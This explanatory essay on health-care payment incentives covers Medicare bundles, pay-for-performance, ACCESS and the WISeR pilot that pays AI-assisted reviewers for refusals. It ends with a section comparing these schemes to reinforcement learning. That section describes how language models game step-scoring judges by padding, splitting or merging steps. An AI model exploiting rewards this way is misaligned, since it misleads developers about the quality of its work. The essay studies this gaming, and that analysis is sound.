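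The savings were clearer after two years. Michael Barnett and colleagues (2019) estimated that bundles had reduced spending by $812 per operation, or 3.1 percent, before counting any bonuses Medicare paid. They found no significant increase in complications and no sign that hospitals were avoiding high-risk patients. Because Medicare chose the areas at random, this is better evidence than most studies of payment offer. It suggests that some patients had benefited little from going to nursing facilities, at least on the measures in insurance claims. Those claims do not record how much work fell to families who looked after patients at home.

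### What happened when hospitals could leave

After two years, Medicare made participation voluntary for half of the hospitals with bundles. *Voluntary Regulation* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2021) found that hospitals were more likely to stay if they could gain revenue without changing anything, or if they had changed their behaviour a lot under the mandatory scheme. A payer wants to keep the second kind of hospital, but it has to pay bonuses to both.

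An invented example shows how this can cost the payer money. Each hospital treats one patient, and the target price is $25,000.

| Hospital | Usual spending | Spending under the bundle | Bonus or penalty | Stays if it can choose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $23,000 | $23,000 | +$2,000 | Yes |
| B | $27,000 | $26,000 | −$1,000 | No |
| C | $26,000 | $23,500 | +$1,500 | Yes |

Without bundles, Medicare pays $76,000 for the three patients. If every hospital has to join, Medicare pays the target price for each patient, $75,000 in total. If hospital B leaves and goes back to treating patients as it did before, Medicare pays $77,000. That is $1,000 more than without bundles, even though the care itself costs $2,500 less.

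Einav and colleagues concluded that the voluntary version gave hospitals inefficient transfers of this kind and left society worse off than the existing payment system did. They calculated that a better design could greatly reduce the transfers.

Medicare had the same problem with a larger voluntary programme, Bundled Payments for Care Improvement Advanced. Zhou, Buxbaum and Ryan (2026) report in *Simulating the Impact of the Transforming Episode Accountability Model* that hospitals chose the types of episode most likely to earn them bonuses. The programme seems to have reduced spending on care, but the bonuses exceeded the reduction. *Inducing Participation and Performance Using Financial Incentives* likewise found that hospitals were more likely to join a voluntary surgical programme if its payment formula predicted a larger gain for them.

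Good results from groups that volunteer for a payment scheme are hard to interpret. Joynt Maddox, Orav and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Physician Group Practice Participation in Bundled Payments*, compared 91 orthopaedic groups that had joined an earlier voluntary programme with 169 similar groups that had not. Medicare's payments per joint replacement fell from $18,257 to $15,320 among the volunteers and from $17,927 to $16,170 among the others, so they fell by $1,180 more among the volunteers. Readmissions also fell more among the volunteers. But these groups may have joined because they already expected to reduce their spending.

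### Mandatory bundles since 2026

In January 2026 Medicare launched the Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM), which is mandatory for nearly 750 hospitals in 188 markets, according to HFMA's *Hospitals can use 2026 to prepare for CMS TEAM bundled payment risk* (2026). It covers joint replacement, surgery for hip and thigh fractures, spinal fusion, heart bypass and major bowel surgery. Each episode ends 30 days after the patient leaves hospital. CMS's *Transforming Episode Accountability Model (TEAM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) gives selection bias and dropouts in voluntary models as reasons for making this one mandatory.

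No hospital has to pay a penalty for 2026. From 2027, most can gain or lose up to 20 percent of the target price, while hospitals with many poor patients can choose to bear less risk. Quality scores can change a bonus by no more than 10 percent. A hospital that spends $3,000 less than the target keeps at least $2,700 even with the worst quality scores, so the incentive to save is much stronger than the incentive to provide good care.

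Medicare will probably not save much. Assuming that hospitals reduce spending by $500 per episode, Zhou and colleagues project savings of $2.6 million in 2026 and $46.6 million in 2030.

Medicare is nevertheless expanding the approach. CMS (2026) announced in July that most hospitals will have to accept 90-day bundles for hip, knee and ankle replacements from January 2028. It estimates that the original joint-replacement programme saved more than $100 million between 2016 and 2024, with no loss of quality.

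### Upcoding, timing and extra episodes

A hospital can also profit from a fixed payment without saving on care. Until 1988, Medicare paid more for many diagnoses if the patient had complications or was over 69. When it dropped the age rule, older patients without complications moved into the lower-paid category, and the difference in pay between the two categories grew. Leemore Dafny (2005) found that hospitals responded mainly by upcoding, which means recording patients under better-paid codes than their conditions justified. They did this most for the diagnoses where the difference had grown most, and for-profit hospitals responded especially strongly. Dafny found little sign that hospitals admitted more of these patients or treated them more intensively.

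Payment thresholds can affect when hospitals discharge patients. Long-term care hospitals treat patients who need a long recovery, and Medicare's payment used to jump by about $13,500 once a patient had stayed a certain number of days. Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2018) found that discharges rose sharply just after that day. Patients whose discharge depended on the threshold were healthier than the others, and the researchers found no convincing evidence of an effect on deaths. They calculated that a different contract could save Medicare about $2,100 per admission without making the hospitals worse off.

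Hospices, which care for dying people, face a yearly limit on Medicare's average payment per patient. A hospice close to the limit can lower its average by enrolling patients late in the year. In *Provider Payment Incentives*, Coe and Rosenkranz found that hospices on track to exceed the limit enrolled 5.7 percent more patients in the last three months and discharged 4.3 percent more alive. The additional patients tended to have longer to live, and their hospice care was more likely to be interrupted.

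Hospitals can also look for more patients. A study summarised in ASHEcon's *Health Care Markets and Public Policy* found that hospitals that gained a lot from a Medicare payment change treated more Medicare patients and shortened stays to make room for them. But Amol Navathe and colleagues (2018) found no significant difference in the growth of joint replacements between markets where hospitals had joined a voluntary bundle programme and markets where none had.

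### Rewarding only what the payer can measure

A payer can reward good care directly instead of fixing the price. This works if the payer knows what each patient needs, as in the laboratory experiment by Brosig-Koch and colleagues. In its second stage, participants earned a bonus whenever they came within one service of the best treatment. For a patient who needed three services, the bonus lowered the most profitable choice under fees from ten services to four. The bonuses improved care under both fees and capitation, helping mildly ill patients most under fees and severely ill patients most under capitation.

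In practice a payer can measure only part of what a doctor does. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) showed that a strong reward for one task can then make a worker neglect others. Suppose a doctor has ten spare hours a week to divide between controlling blood pressure, which the payer can measure, and listening for problems patients have not mentioned, which it cannot. After *t* hours on either task, further time on it is worth 100 − 10*t* dollars an hour to patients. The doctor values a dollar of benefit to patients as much as a dollar of her own.

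| Bonus per hour on blood pressure | Hours on blood pressure | Hours spent listening | Measured benefit | Unmeasured benefit | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5 | 5 | $375 | $375 | $750 |
| $40 | 7 | 3 | $455 | $255 | $710 |
| $100 | 10 | 0 | $500 | $0 | $500 |

With a $40 bonus, the payer sees a 21 percent improvement in blood pressure care, but patients are worse off overall.

A bonus can still be worthwhile if it leads the doctor to work longer instead of taking time from other tasks. For one measured task and one unmeasured task, Holmström and Milgrom's result is

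best bonus = (*M* − *k* × *U*) / (1 + *R*).

*M* and *U* are the values of another hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and *k* is how many hours of unmeasured work each extra hour of measured work displaces. *R* is larger when luck affects the measurement more and when the doctor dislikes risk more. In the example, the two tasks are equally valuable at the start, so *M* equals *U*, and each extra hour of measured work displaces an hour of unmeasured work, so *k* is 1. The best bonus is therefore zero. If another hour of either task were worth $60 but an extra hour of measured work displaced only half an hour of unmeasured work, the best bonus would be $30 if luck didn't affect the measurement and $15 if *R* were 1.

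Holmström and Milgrom also suggested giving the two tasks to different people. A nurse who only manages blood pressure can earn a bonus for it without neglecting patients' other problems.

### Britain's bonuses for family doctors

In April 2004 Britain introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, one of the largest tests of pay-for-performance. It paid general practices for their performance on 146 measures, such as recording and controlling blood pressure, and could provide about a quarter of a practice's income. Tim Doran and colleagues (2006) found that in the first year the typical English practice met the clinical targets for 83 percent of eligible patients.

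Much of that care was already improving before the bonuses. Stephen Campbell and colleagues (2009) followed 42 practices from 1998 to 2007. When the scheme began, care for asthma and diabetes improved faster than before, but care for heart disease did not. By 2007 improvement had slowed for all three conditions. Among patients with asthma or heart disease, the quality of care that earned no bonus had declined. Patients also became less likely to see their usual doctor. Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts the decline in unrewarded care, though other changes in general practice could have contributed. In a later study of 148 practices, Doran and colleagues (2011) also found that unrewarded care fell below its earlier trend, but only slightly.

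Practices could exclude patients from the calculation, such as those who were too frail for the treatment or refused it. Without this rule, a doctor might have pressed a dying patient to take cholesterol tablets. But a practice could raise its score by excluding patients it had failed to treat. The typical practice excluded 6 percent of patients in the first year, while about 1 percent of practices excluded more than 15 percent. Hugh Gravelle, Matt Sutton and Ada Ma (2010) found signs in Scottish data that some practices used exclusions to earn more.

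Some of the recorded improvement depended on the bonuses continuing. Mark Minchin and colleagues (2018) studied 12 measures that lost their bonuses in 2014, and recorded performance fell on all of them. The fall was largest for advice about lifestyle, which doctors have to record by hand, and much smaller for laboratory tests, which often enter the record automatically. Doctors may therefore have kept giving some of this advice without recording it, in which case the bonuses had partly paid for record-keeping.

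The scheme may not have saved many lives. Andrew Ryan and colleagues (2016) compared deaths in Britain with those in a weighted combination of other rich countries. They estimated that by 2010 the scheme was preventing about 4 deaths per 100,000 people each year from the diseases it targeted. The uncertainty ranged from 8 fewer deaths to 1 more, so a worthwhile benefit is possible, but they could not confirm it.

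### Penalties for readmissions

In October 2012 Medicare began penalising American hospitals with unusually high readmission rates for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. The maximum penalty later reached 3 percent of a hospital's basic Medicare payments. Rachael Zuckerman and colleagues (2016) found that readmission rates for these conditions fell from 21.5 percent in 2007 to 17.8 percent in 2015. Rates for other conditions fell less, from 15.3 to 13.1 percent.

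Changes in record-keeping explain part of the fall. Medicare compares each hospital's readmissions with the number it expects given how sick the patients are. If 20 percent of patients return when Medicare predicted 19 percent from their records, the hospital looks worse than average. If the hospital records more of their other illnesses and the prediction rises to 21 percent, it looks better than average without any change in care. Around 2011, a new billing format let hospitals list more diagnoses per patient. Christopher Ody and colleagues (2019) estimated that the new format accounted for about half of the apparent fall in risk-adjusted readmissions. Many of the added illnesses were probably real, so the hospitals need not have cheated.

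Researchers still disagree about whether the readmission penalties increased deaths. Hospitals can avoid readmissions by caring for patients better or by refusing to readmit patients who need it. Ankur Gupta and colleagues (2018) examined 115,245 patients with heart failure and found that the share who died within 30 days of discharge rose from 7.2 to 8.6 percent after the penalties began. Rishi Wadhera and colleagues (2018) also found that deaths after discharge increased for heart failure and pneumonia, mainly among patients who were not readmitted.

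Deaths after discharge from heart failure were already rising before Congress passed the readmission penalties in 2010. Rohan Khera and colleagues (2018) concluded that deaths rose no faster afterwards than the earlier trend implied, whereas Wadhera and colleagues concluded that they rose faster. They disagree largely about how to project that trend and whether patients admitted in later years were sicker. Nobody randomised the penalties, so neither side can settle the question. Fewer readmissions are also weak evidence of better care, because patients who die at home are not readmitted.

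Medicare is extending the penalties. Hospitals will be liable for readmissions after sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from the 2030 financial year.

### Luck and sicker patients

A small practice can have a bad year by chance. Suppose 2 percent of patients die after an operation at an average practice and 4 percent at a dangerous one. Each practice treats 100 patients a year, and the payer penalises any practice with at least four deaths. The payer will penalise 14 percent of the average practices and miss 43 percent of the dangerous ones. If one practice in ten is dangerous, more than two-thirds of the penalised practices will be average.

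With 10,000 patients each, an average practice would typically have 200 deaths and a dangerous one 400, so a payer could easily tell them apart, but few providers are that large. Justin Dimick, Gilbert Welch and John Birkmeyer (2004) examined seven kinds of surgery for which experts had proposed deaths as a measure of quality. Heart bypass was the only one that most hospitals performed often enough for a doubled death rate to be detectable.

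Medicare has tried to limit the problem. In TEAM, a hospital owes no penalty for a type of operation if it had fewer than 31 such cases in the baseline period. Medicare is also making some of its measures of deaths more reliable by adding patients with private Medicare Advantage plans. But another of its programmes cuts payments by 1 percent for the quarter of hospitals with the most infections and other conditions acquired in hospital, so a quarter of hospitals will lose money every year, even if all of them improve or if they differ only by luck.

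Having more patients doesn't help a hospital if they are sicker or poorer than the payer's formula assumes. *Association of the Mandatory Medicare Bundled Payment With Joint Replacement Outcomes* (Kim, Meath and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,165 hospitals under the joint-replacement trial. Hospitals with many poor patients reduced spending by about as much as the others, but they needed to cut more to earn a bonus, and fewer of them received one. A payer could adjust the target for poverty as well as illness, but that risks accepting worse care for poor patients.

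### Medicare's payments for healthier patients

On 5 July 2026, Medicare began Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS), a ten-year voluntary programme that pays partly for results in treating chronic conditions. Participants include online clinics and makers of apps and wearable devices. *New Medicare ACCESS model aims to reward results, not volume* (Payerchin, 2026) quotes Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the American health secretary, defending the idea at an event: "When we pay for activity instead of outcomes, we get more activity."

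For organisations that treat people with high blood pressure or early risks of heart disease, CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* sets the price at $360 per patient for the first year and $180 for later years. Medicare pays 80 percent of this, or $288 in the first year, and patients owe the rest unless the organisation waives it. In the first year, Medicare pays $24 a month until it has paid half of its share, and withholds the other $144 until the year ends.

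A patient counts as a success only if she meets every target that applies to her. Her systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, must fall below 130 or drop by at least 15 points. She must lose 5 percent of her weight, or finish below the threshold for obesity without having gained more than 5 percent. Patients with high cholesterol or prediabetes have further targets. Patients who drop out or whose final results are missing count as failures.

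The organisation receives full payment if at least half of its patients succeed. Below that, Medicare divides the success rate by 50 percent and pays that share of the full payment, but never less than half of it.

| Patients who succeed, out of 100 | Share of full payment | Medicare pays | Reward for one more success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | $14,400 | $0 |
| 30 | 60% | $17,280 | $576 |
| 40 | 80% | $23,040 | $576 |
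| 50 | 100% | $28,800 | $0 |
| 80 | 100% | $28,800 | $0 |

A second test discourages organisations from leaving the work to others. At least 90 percent of patients must avoid starting certain treatments for the same condition elsewhere. If only 80 percent do, Medicare multiplies the payment by 80/90, a cut of about 11 percent. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* limits this cut to 25 percent and applies only the larger cut if an organisation fails both tests.

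Between 25 and 50 successes, each additional success earns the organisation $576, twice what Medicare pays for a patient. Outside that range, another success doesn't directly raise the payment, although Medicare will publish results and can remove organisations that do badly. If an organisation's expected results just meet the target for full payment, luck can only reduce what it receives. If each of its patients has an even chance of success, it will lose on average about 4 percent of its payment with 100 patients and about 9 percent with 20.

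The targets depend on each patient's starting point, which gives organisations less reason to avoid people with very high blood pressure. But someone who starts at 160 has to improve by 15 points, compared with only 3 for someone who starts at 132. People with more conditions are also less likely to meet every target. If patients have an independent 80 percent chance of meeting each target, 64 percent of those with two targets will meet both, but only 41 percent of those with four will meet all four. An organisation that treated only the second group would lose 18 percent of its payment for equally good care. McDermott+'s *Assessing ACCESS* lists the lack of adjustment for severity among the concerns about the programme.

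Organisations can also choose when to take the final reading. They may report success up to 90 days before the end of the year, or up to 180 days before for chronic pain, depression and anxiety. The success still counts if the patient then gets worse. Blood pressure and pain fluctuate, and people often seek help when they feel worst, so some will meet a target without effective treatment.

Paying for results can also lead to overtreatment. The organisation does not pay for medicines, so it can add another blood pressure tablet to reach the target, even if the tablet makes an elderly patient dizzy. Medicare plans to monitor this and can remove organisations that persistently overtreat.

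It is too early to know whether patients benefit, because the first year of care does not end until July 2027. By September 2026 Medicare had accepted 160 organisations, and private insurers covering 165 million people had pledged to adopt similar payments. The programme will expand in spring 2027 to cover heart failure, chronic lung disease, substance use disorders and quitting tobacco (Vaidya, *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027*, 2026). In November Medicare was writing to patients about the programme (NCPA, *CMS is spreading the word on ACCESS*, 2026). Both organisations and patients volunteer, so the results will be harder to interpret than those of the joint-replacement trial.

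### Paying for treatment only after a positive test

Many of these problems arise because the person who receives the money also reports what the patient needs or how she fared. A payer can make payment depend on a test that is hard to manipulate. Dieci, Gertler and colleagues (2026), in *Tying Incentives to Information*, tried this in 140 Kenyan pharmacies, where customers often buy malaria medicine without knowing whether they have malaria. They randomly assigned the pharmacies to different contracts, which subsidised a rapid test and subsidised the medicine only for customers who tested positive. Some contracts gave the money to the customer and others paid the pharmacy.

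Both kinds of contract roughly tripled testing and sharply reduced purchases of malaria medicine by people who tested negative. Discounts for customers worked by lowering the price, while rewards for pharmacies worked through the information and advice the pharmacies gave. Sellers influenced what customers wanted, as in supplier-induced demand, but here the contract gave them a reason to steer customers away from needless medicine.

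The contracts worked well partly because customers greatly overestimated their risk of malaria. Suppose a woman thinks she has an 80 percent chance of having it, when the true chance is 20 percent. She sees little point in a test, because she expects it to confirm what she already believes. But if a positive test brings a $2 discount on the medicine, she expects to gain $1.60 by getting tested. The discount costs the payer only 40 cents on average. The researchers estimate that spending the money on such discounts would produce four times the welfare gains of free testing.

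The Kenyan experiment supports Howard and colleagues' view that coverage should depend on the test result, but malaria is an unusually easy case. The rapid test is cheap and usually right, and a payer can check it more easily than a doctor's opinion, though a pharmacy would have a reason to invent positive results if it could. No comparable test shows whether a woman in labour needs a caesarean or a man with back pain needs surgery. For some treatments that require judgement, insurers ask a reviewer to approve the request in advance, as Medicare does in its WISeR pilot.

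## What happens when an AI-assisted reviewer is paid for the care it refuses?

On 1 January 2026, Medicare began its Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model (WISeR) in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot leaves doctors' fees unchanged, but a reviewer now checks whether certain treatments meet Medicare's rules before Medicare pays for them. In each state, one technology company reviews the treatments with the help of AI and earns a share of the spending that its refusals prevent.

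The argument for the pilot starts with the incentive that fees give doctors to bill for more services. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) attributes some waste to this incentive and cites an estimate that Medicare spent between $1.9 billion and $5.8 billion on low-value care in 2022. Lowering fees to reduce this waste would also discourage care that patients need, whereas a reviewer can in principle refuse only the requests that break the rules.

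Medicare had already tried this on a small scale. CMS reports that Medicare spent $51 million on five outpatient treatments, including eyelid and nose surgery, in the last six months of 2019. It then began to require approval for them, and spent $35 million in the same months of 2023. It also required approval for regular non-emergency ambulance rides, and an evaluation found no increase in emergency visits, hospital admissions or deaths.

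For WISeR, CMS mostly chose treatments that can wait, already have written coverage rules and have a history of overuse. The list includes steroid injections into the spine for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and some neck operations. It also includes the knee operation that some Florida surgeons kept performing after a trial found no benefit.

A doctor can ask for approval first, and the company should normally answer within three days. Or she can treat the patient and send the bill, and the company then checks the records before Medicare pays. A refusal at that point can cost the doctor her fee, but the patient has already been treated. The software may approve a request by itself, but a clinician has to confirm every refusal, which is why *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (Bair, 2026) describes the reviews as AI-assisted.

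### How a refusal earns money

Medicare's ordinary contractors also review some claims, but CMS pays them based on what the reviews cost, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. WISeR companies earn money only when they refuse care. CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets out the payment calculation in four steps. In the example below, a company refuses a spinal injection, and the benchmark and discount are invented.

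| Step | What it means | Figure | Payment so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional benchmark | Medicare's average spending on a visit that includes this treatment, usually over the previous 12 months | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Discount | Share of claims for the treatment that ordinary contractors refused as medically unnecessary in 2025 | 4% | $960 |
| Payment rate | The company's share, which is the same for every treatment | 25% | $240 |
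| Quality adjustment | 100, 95 or 90 percent, depending on the company's quality score | 100% | $240 |

With the lowest quality score, the company would receive $216. It receives nothing for an approval, however carefully it has read the file.

The discount exists because ordinary contractors would have refused some of these requests anyway, but it seems too small. Suppose the company refuses 20 of every 100 requests, and contractors would have refused four of those 20. The company has added only 16 refusals, which save an extra $16,000, and a quarter of that is $4,000. The formula instead pays for all 20 refusals at a 4 percent discount, which comes to $4,800.

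The company can also profit from refusing a patient who qualifies. Suppose a review costs it $20 and a clinician's confirmation of a refusal costs another $30. If it approves her, it loses $20. If it refuses her and her doctor gives up, it makes $190. If her doctor resubmits the request and succeeds, the company pays for a second review and loses $70 in total. With these invented costs, refusing qualified patients is more profitable than approving them if at least one in five of those refusals stands.

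The quality adjustment does little to change this. A company with 1,000 standing refusals and a full quality score earns $240,000. If careless refusals reduce its score to the lowest band, another 112 refusals make up the loss.

The doctor earns more if the patient has the injection, and the reviewer earns more if the patient goes without it. These biases need not cancel out, because the reviewer's decision stands unless someone challenges it. A practice on capitation also saves money by doing less, but it may lose dissatisfied patients or have to treat patients who get worse. A WISeR company faces neither risk, since patients cannot choose their reviewer and the company does not pay for their later care.

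A flat fee per review, however, would let a company earn just as much by approving everything without looking, whereas a share of the savings gives it a reason to search for waste.

### What the safeguards can catch

CMS argues that its rules make wrongful refusals unprofitable. Its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes the main safeguards, each of which catches only some errors.

| Safeguard | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
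|---|---|---|
| A clinician confirms every refusal | The software overlooks something in the patient's records | The clinician trusts the software too much, or correctly finds the paperwork incomplete although the patient needs the treatment |
| CMS audits the companies | A company often refuses requests that meet Medicare's rules | Mistakes in cases that CMS does not audit |
| One payment per patient and treatment | A company refuses the same request several times to collect several payments | A single wrongful refusal that the doctor accepts |
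| No payment after a successful appeal | A wrongful refusal that the doctor or patient contests | A wrongly refused patient who never appeals |

The clinician works for the company that profits from the refusal. Even without this conflict of interest, people who check a computer's recommendation often accept it. The guide also lets companies refuse a request because of technical errors, so a clinician can follow the rules exactly and still refuse care that a patient needs.

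Audits can have more serious consequences than the quality adjustment. CMS can demand a plan to correct the problems, withhold payment or remove the company from the pilot. With six years of the programme ahead, the threat of removal could outweigh the profit from some extra refusals, depending on how many cases CMS audits and how quickly it acts.

The appeal rule has a large gap, because nobody can appeal until Medicare has denied a claim. For there to be a claim, the doctor has to provide the treatment despite the refusal, after warning the patient that Medicare may not cover it. A patient who cannot risk the bill goes without the treatment and so cannot appeal.

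A doctor whose request is refused can resubmit it any number of times and can ask to discuss it with one of the review company's clinicians. If the doctor succeeds within 120 days, the company loses its payment for the refusal. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* points out that the company also bears the cost of each new review, which gives it a reason to decide correctly the first time. But these incentives work only if enough doctors persist. After 120 days the same request counts as new, so the company can earn a second payment by refusing it again.

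CMS is also introducing an exemption for doctors who make at least ten requests and have at least 90 percent of them approved. This spares careful doctors needless paperwork. But a wrongful refusal lowers a doctor's approval rate, so a company that refuses too much also keeps more doctors under review.

No part of the current formula depends on patients' outcomes, unlike the payments in Medicare's ACCESS programme. CMS has said it may monitor whether patients refused care go on to have surgery or take more pain medicine, and may later add further measures to the formula.

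### Did patients receive less care?

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the pilot in *JAMA* in October 2026. They used a database of electronic health records covering more than 300 million patients, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. They compared monthly use of the targeted treatments in the six pilot states with use in the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after it.

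| Fall compared with the trend in other states | January to March | April to June | First six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steroid injections into the spine | 21% | 9% | 15% |
| Other targeted treatments | 21% | 18% | About 20% |

CMS had planned to include some other treatments in the reviews but never did, and use of those treatments did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the reviews caused most of the fall, since a general decline in the six states should have affected both groups of treatments.

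Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, reports that unadjusted injection counts fell by 7 percent in the pilot states and rose by 14 percent elsewhere, so much of the estimated effect reflects growth elsewhere rather than a decline in the pilot states. Use of the treatments CMS left out of the reviews fell by 2 percent in the pilot states and rose by 5 percent elsewhere. That gap could be chance, but something other than the reviews may explain a small part of the result. Levin-Scherz also says that the counts include patients outside Medicare, whereas the university says they cover only traditional Medicare patients. If he is right, the effect on the patients whose care WISeR reviews was probably larger.

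The effect on injections shrank by more than half within six months. Doctors may have learned what to write in their requests, and the companies may have worked through their early problems. A backlog may also have delayed some injections from winter to spring. Brown University's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) quotes Barnett's concern that the extra work might bring "relatively little change in who gets care".

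That work can be a burden even for patients who get their treatment. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who has had regular spinal injections for years. On one trip to his clinic he learned that he now needed approval and had to come back, so he spent ten hours on the road for one injection. In the study, his care would count as unchanged or only delayed.

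### Was the refused care unnecessary?

Neprash says the study cannot show "whether the care not received was wasteful or necessary". Health records show how many injections doctors gave, but not how patients who went without one would have felt if they had received it. Because CMS picked treatments that doctors often overuse, refused care is more likely to be unnecessary here than in most of medicine. But CMS also included treatments that clearly help some people, such as deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease.

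Internal records give some idea of how often the companies refused requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued CMS for the records in March 2026 and published about 1,000 pages in September. Cohen (2026) introduces them in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. These totals do not show how many refusals were wrong or how many patients got approval on a second attempt.

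The records also contain complaints from doctors' offices in Ohio. One complaint described three patients with painful spinal fractures crying while they waited for an answer, and another reported waits of more than six weeks. EFF concludes that the delays harmed patients. The complaints make that likely in some cases, but they cannot show how common such harm was. They come from people who chose to fill in a feedback form and who earn fees from the treatments.

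A survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State suggests that the delays there were widespread. Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear*, reports that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two. A patient who is never refused an injection may still spend those extra weeks in pain waiting for it.

CMS could find out more by having independent doctors review a random sample of requests without knowing what the companies decided. If the doctors would have approved 30 of every 100 refused requests, the companies are refusing care to many patients who qualify. The sample should also include approved requests, because the companies are supposed to stop wasteful care too.

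### Is the payment rule to blame?

A company can wrongly refuse care because it profits from refusals or because it is badly organised. CMS sent warning letters to four of the six companies in the first three months, and most of its complaints were about organisation.

| Date | Company and state | CMS's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days |
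| 20 February | Innovaccer, Ohio | Its online portal was still not working after an extension to 5 February |
| 27 February | Zyter, Arizona | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients |
| 17 March | Virtix Health, Washington | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and its pattern of refusals raised questions |

Genzeon took "full responsibility" and replied that it had dealt with most of the causes. Zyter blamed technical problems after a late start and said the problems had not affected its clinical reviews. CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care.

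Missing letters and broken portals are poor evidence of a profit motive, since a company earns nothing from a request it has not decided. Before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready, which meant giving up any payment for requests it could have refused.

Virtix looks more like a company responding to the payment rule. It refused more than half of its requests, and CMS questioned the pattern. But doctors who were new to the process may have sent it incomplete forms, or it may have received more requests that broke Medicare's rules. Innovaccer worked under the same formula and began by approving everything, so the formula alone cannot determine how often a company refuses.

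In May 2026 the GAO found that the notice launching WISeR was a rule, which the government should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The health department had argued that the notice was only guidance. The finding concerns legal procedure, so it does not show whether particular refusals were justified either. Congress may still end the pilot, since the law that now funds the government expires on 11 December and opponents could use the next funding law to stop it.

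Neprash and Barnett's study cannot separate the effect of the payment rule from the effect of the reviews, because it compares states that have both with states that have neither. CMS could separate them by paying the company a flat fee for a randomly chosen set of requests, while keeping the coverage rules and audits the same. If wrongful refusals were equally common with the flat fee, the share of savings would not be causing them.

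CMS could also test whether profit drives refusals without changing any payments. Under the present formula, refusing a treatment with a benchmark of $20,000 earns a company 20 times as much as refusing one with a benchmark of $1,000, if the discount is the same. If profit drives the refusals, independent doctors should find more mistaken refusals among expensive treatments than among cheap ones that are equally hard to judge.

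## What happens when AI models are trained with rewards per step or per result?

AI developers face a choice much like Medicare's, because they can reward each step of a model's work or only the result. They can study the consequences more easily than Medicare can, since they can train the same model twice under different rewards.

The usual method is reinforcement learning. A language model writes several answers to the same problem, and a checker gives each answer a score, called the reward. Software then adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely. After many rounds, the model tends to do whatever scored well, whether or not the developer intended it.

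In one common version, the adjustment for each answer depends on

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Suppose a model writes 16 answers, and the checker gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If eight answers are correct, the formula gives each +1. If only one is correct, that answer gets about +3.9. A rare success therefore changes the model a great deal, even if the answer got its point by exploiting a flaw in the checker.

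An outcome reward scores only the final result, for example by checking an answer against a key or by running tests on a program. A process reward scores each intermediate step. The step scores usually come from a second AI model, the judge, because people cannot read millions of solutions. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such judges, reports that step scores often help choose the best of several finished solutions, but that their advantage is less clear in reinforcement learning.

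### How far the comparison with doctors goes

If the developer adds up the step scores, the reward works like fee-for-service. Each extra step with a positive score raises the total, just as each extra check-up raised the obstetrician's income. An outcome reward works like payment for results, since the number of steps doesn't affect it.

A doctor wants the fee for a service, and if the payer abolishes the fee, she loses that reason to provide the service. A training reward instead works by changing what the model tends to do, whether or not the model wants a high score. The tendency remains after the developer releases the model and stops scoring it.

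There is also no income effect, because a model has no lost income to make up when its scores fall. Under the formula above, halving every reward has no effect, since the average and the standard deviation halve too. An extra step doesn't lower the model's reward unless the developer adds a penalty for it, so a model may keep going until it reaches its maximum length, whereas a doctor on fees stops when a service costs more than it pays or when her conscience troubles her.

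Finally, the developer can read every step the model writes, whereas no medical record contains a doctor's private opinion. These steps can provide some evidence of whether the model recognised that it was taking a shortcut, although they may not reveal everything that influenced its answer.

### Padding, splitting and merging

In this invented example, a judge scores the steps of a solution to a maths problem.

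| Solution | How the developer combines the scores | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps, each scored 0.9 | Sum | 3.6 |
| The same solution padded to twelve steps, each scored 0.9 | Sum | 10.8 |
| Three correct steps and one wrong one | Share of steps that are correct | 0.75 |
| The three correct steps split into nine, and the same wrong one | Share of steps that are correct | 0.90 |
| Everything merged into one step, which the judge accepts | Share of steps that are correct | 1.00 |

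Padding triples the first reward without improving the solution. Rewarding the share of correct steps instead of the sum removes the gain from padding a perfect solution, but the model can still raise a flawed solution's score by splitting its correct steps or hiding the mistake inside a larger step.

Such failures occur in real training. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model, on about 8,000 problems. The judge that scored each step was trained on human ratings of individual steps. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed after 25 rounds. By round 80 the model averaged about 30 percent on five maths tests, down from 39.5 percent before training.

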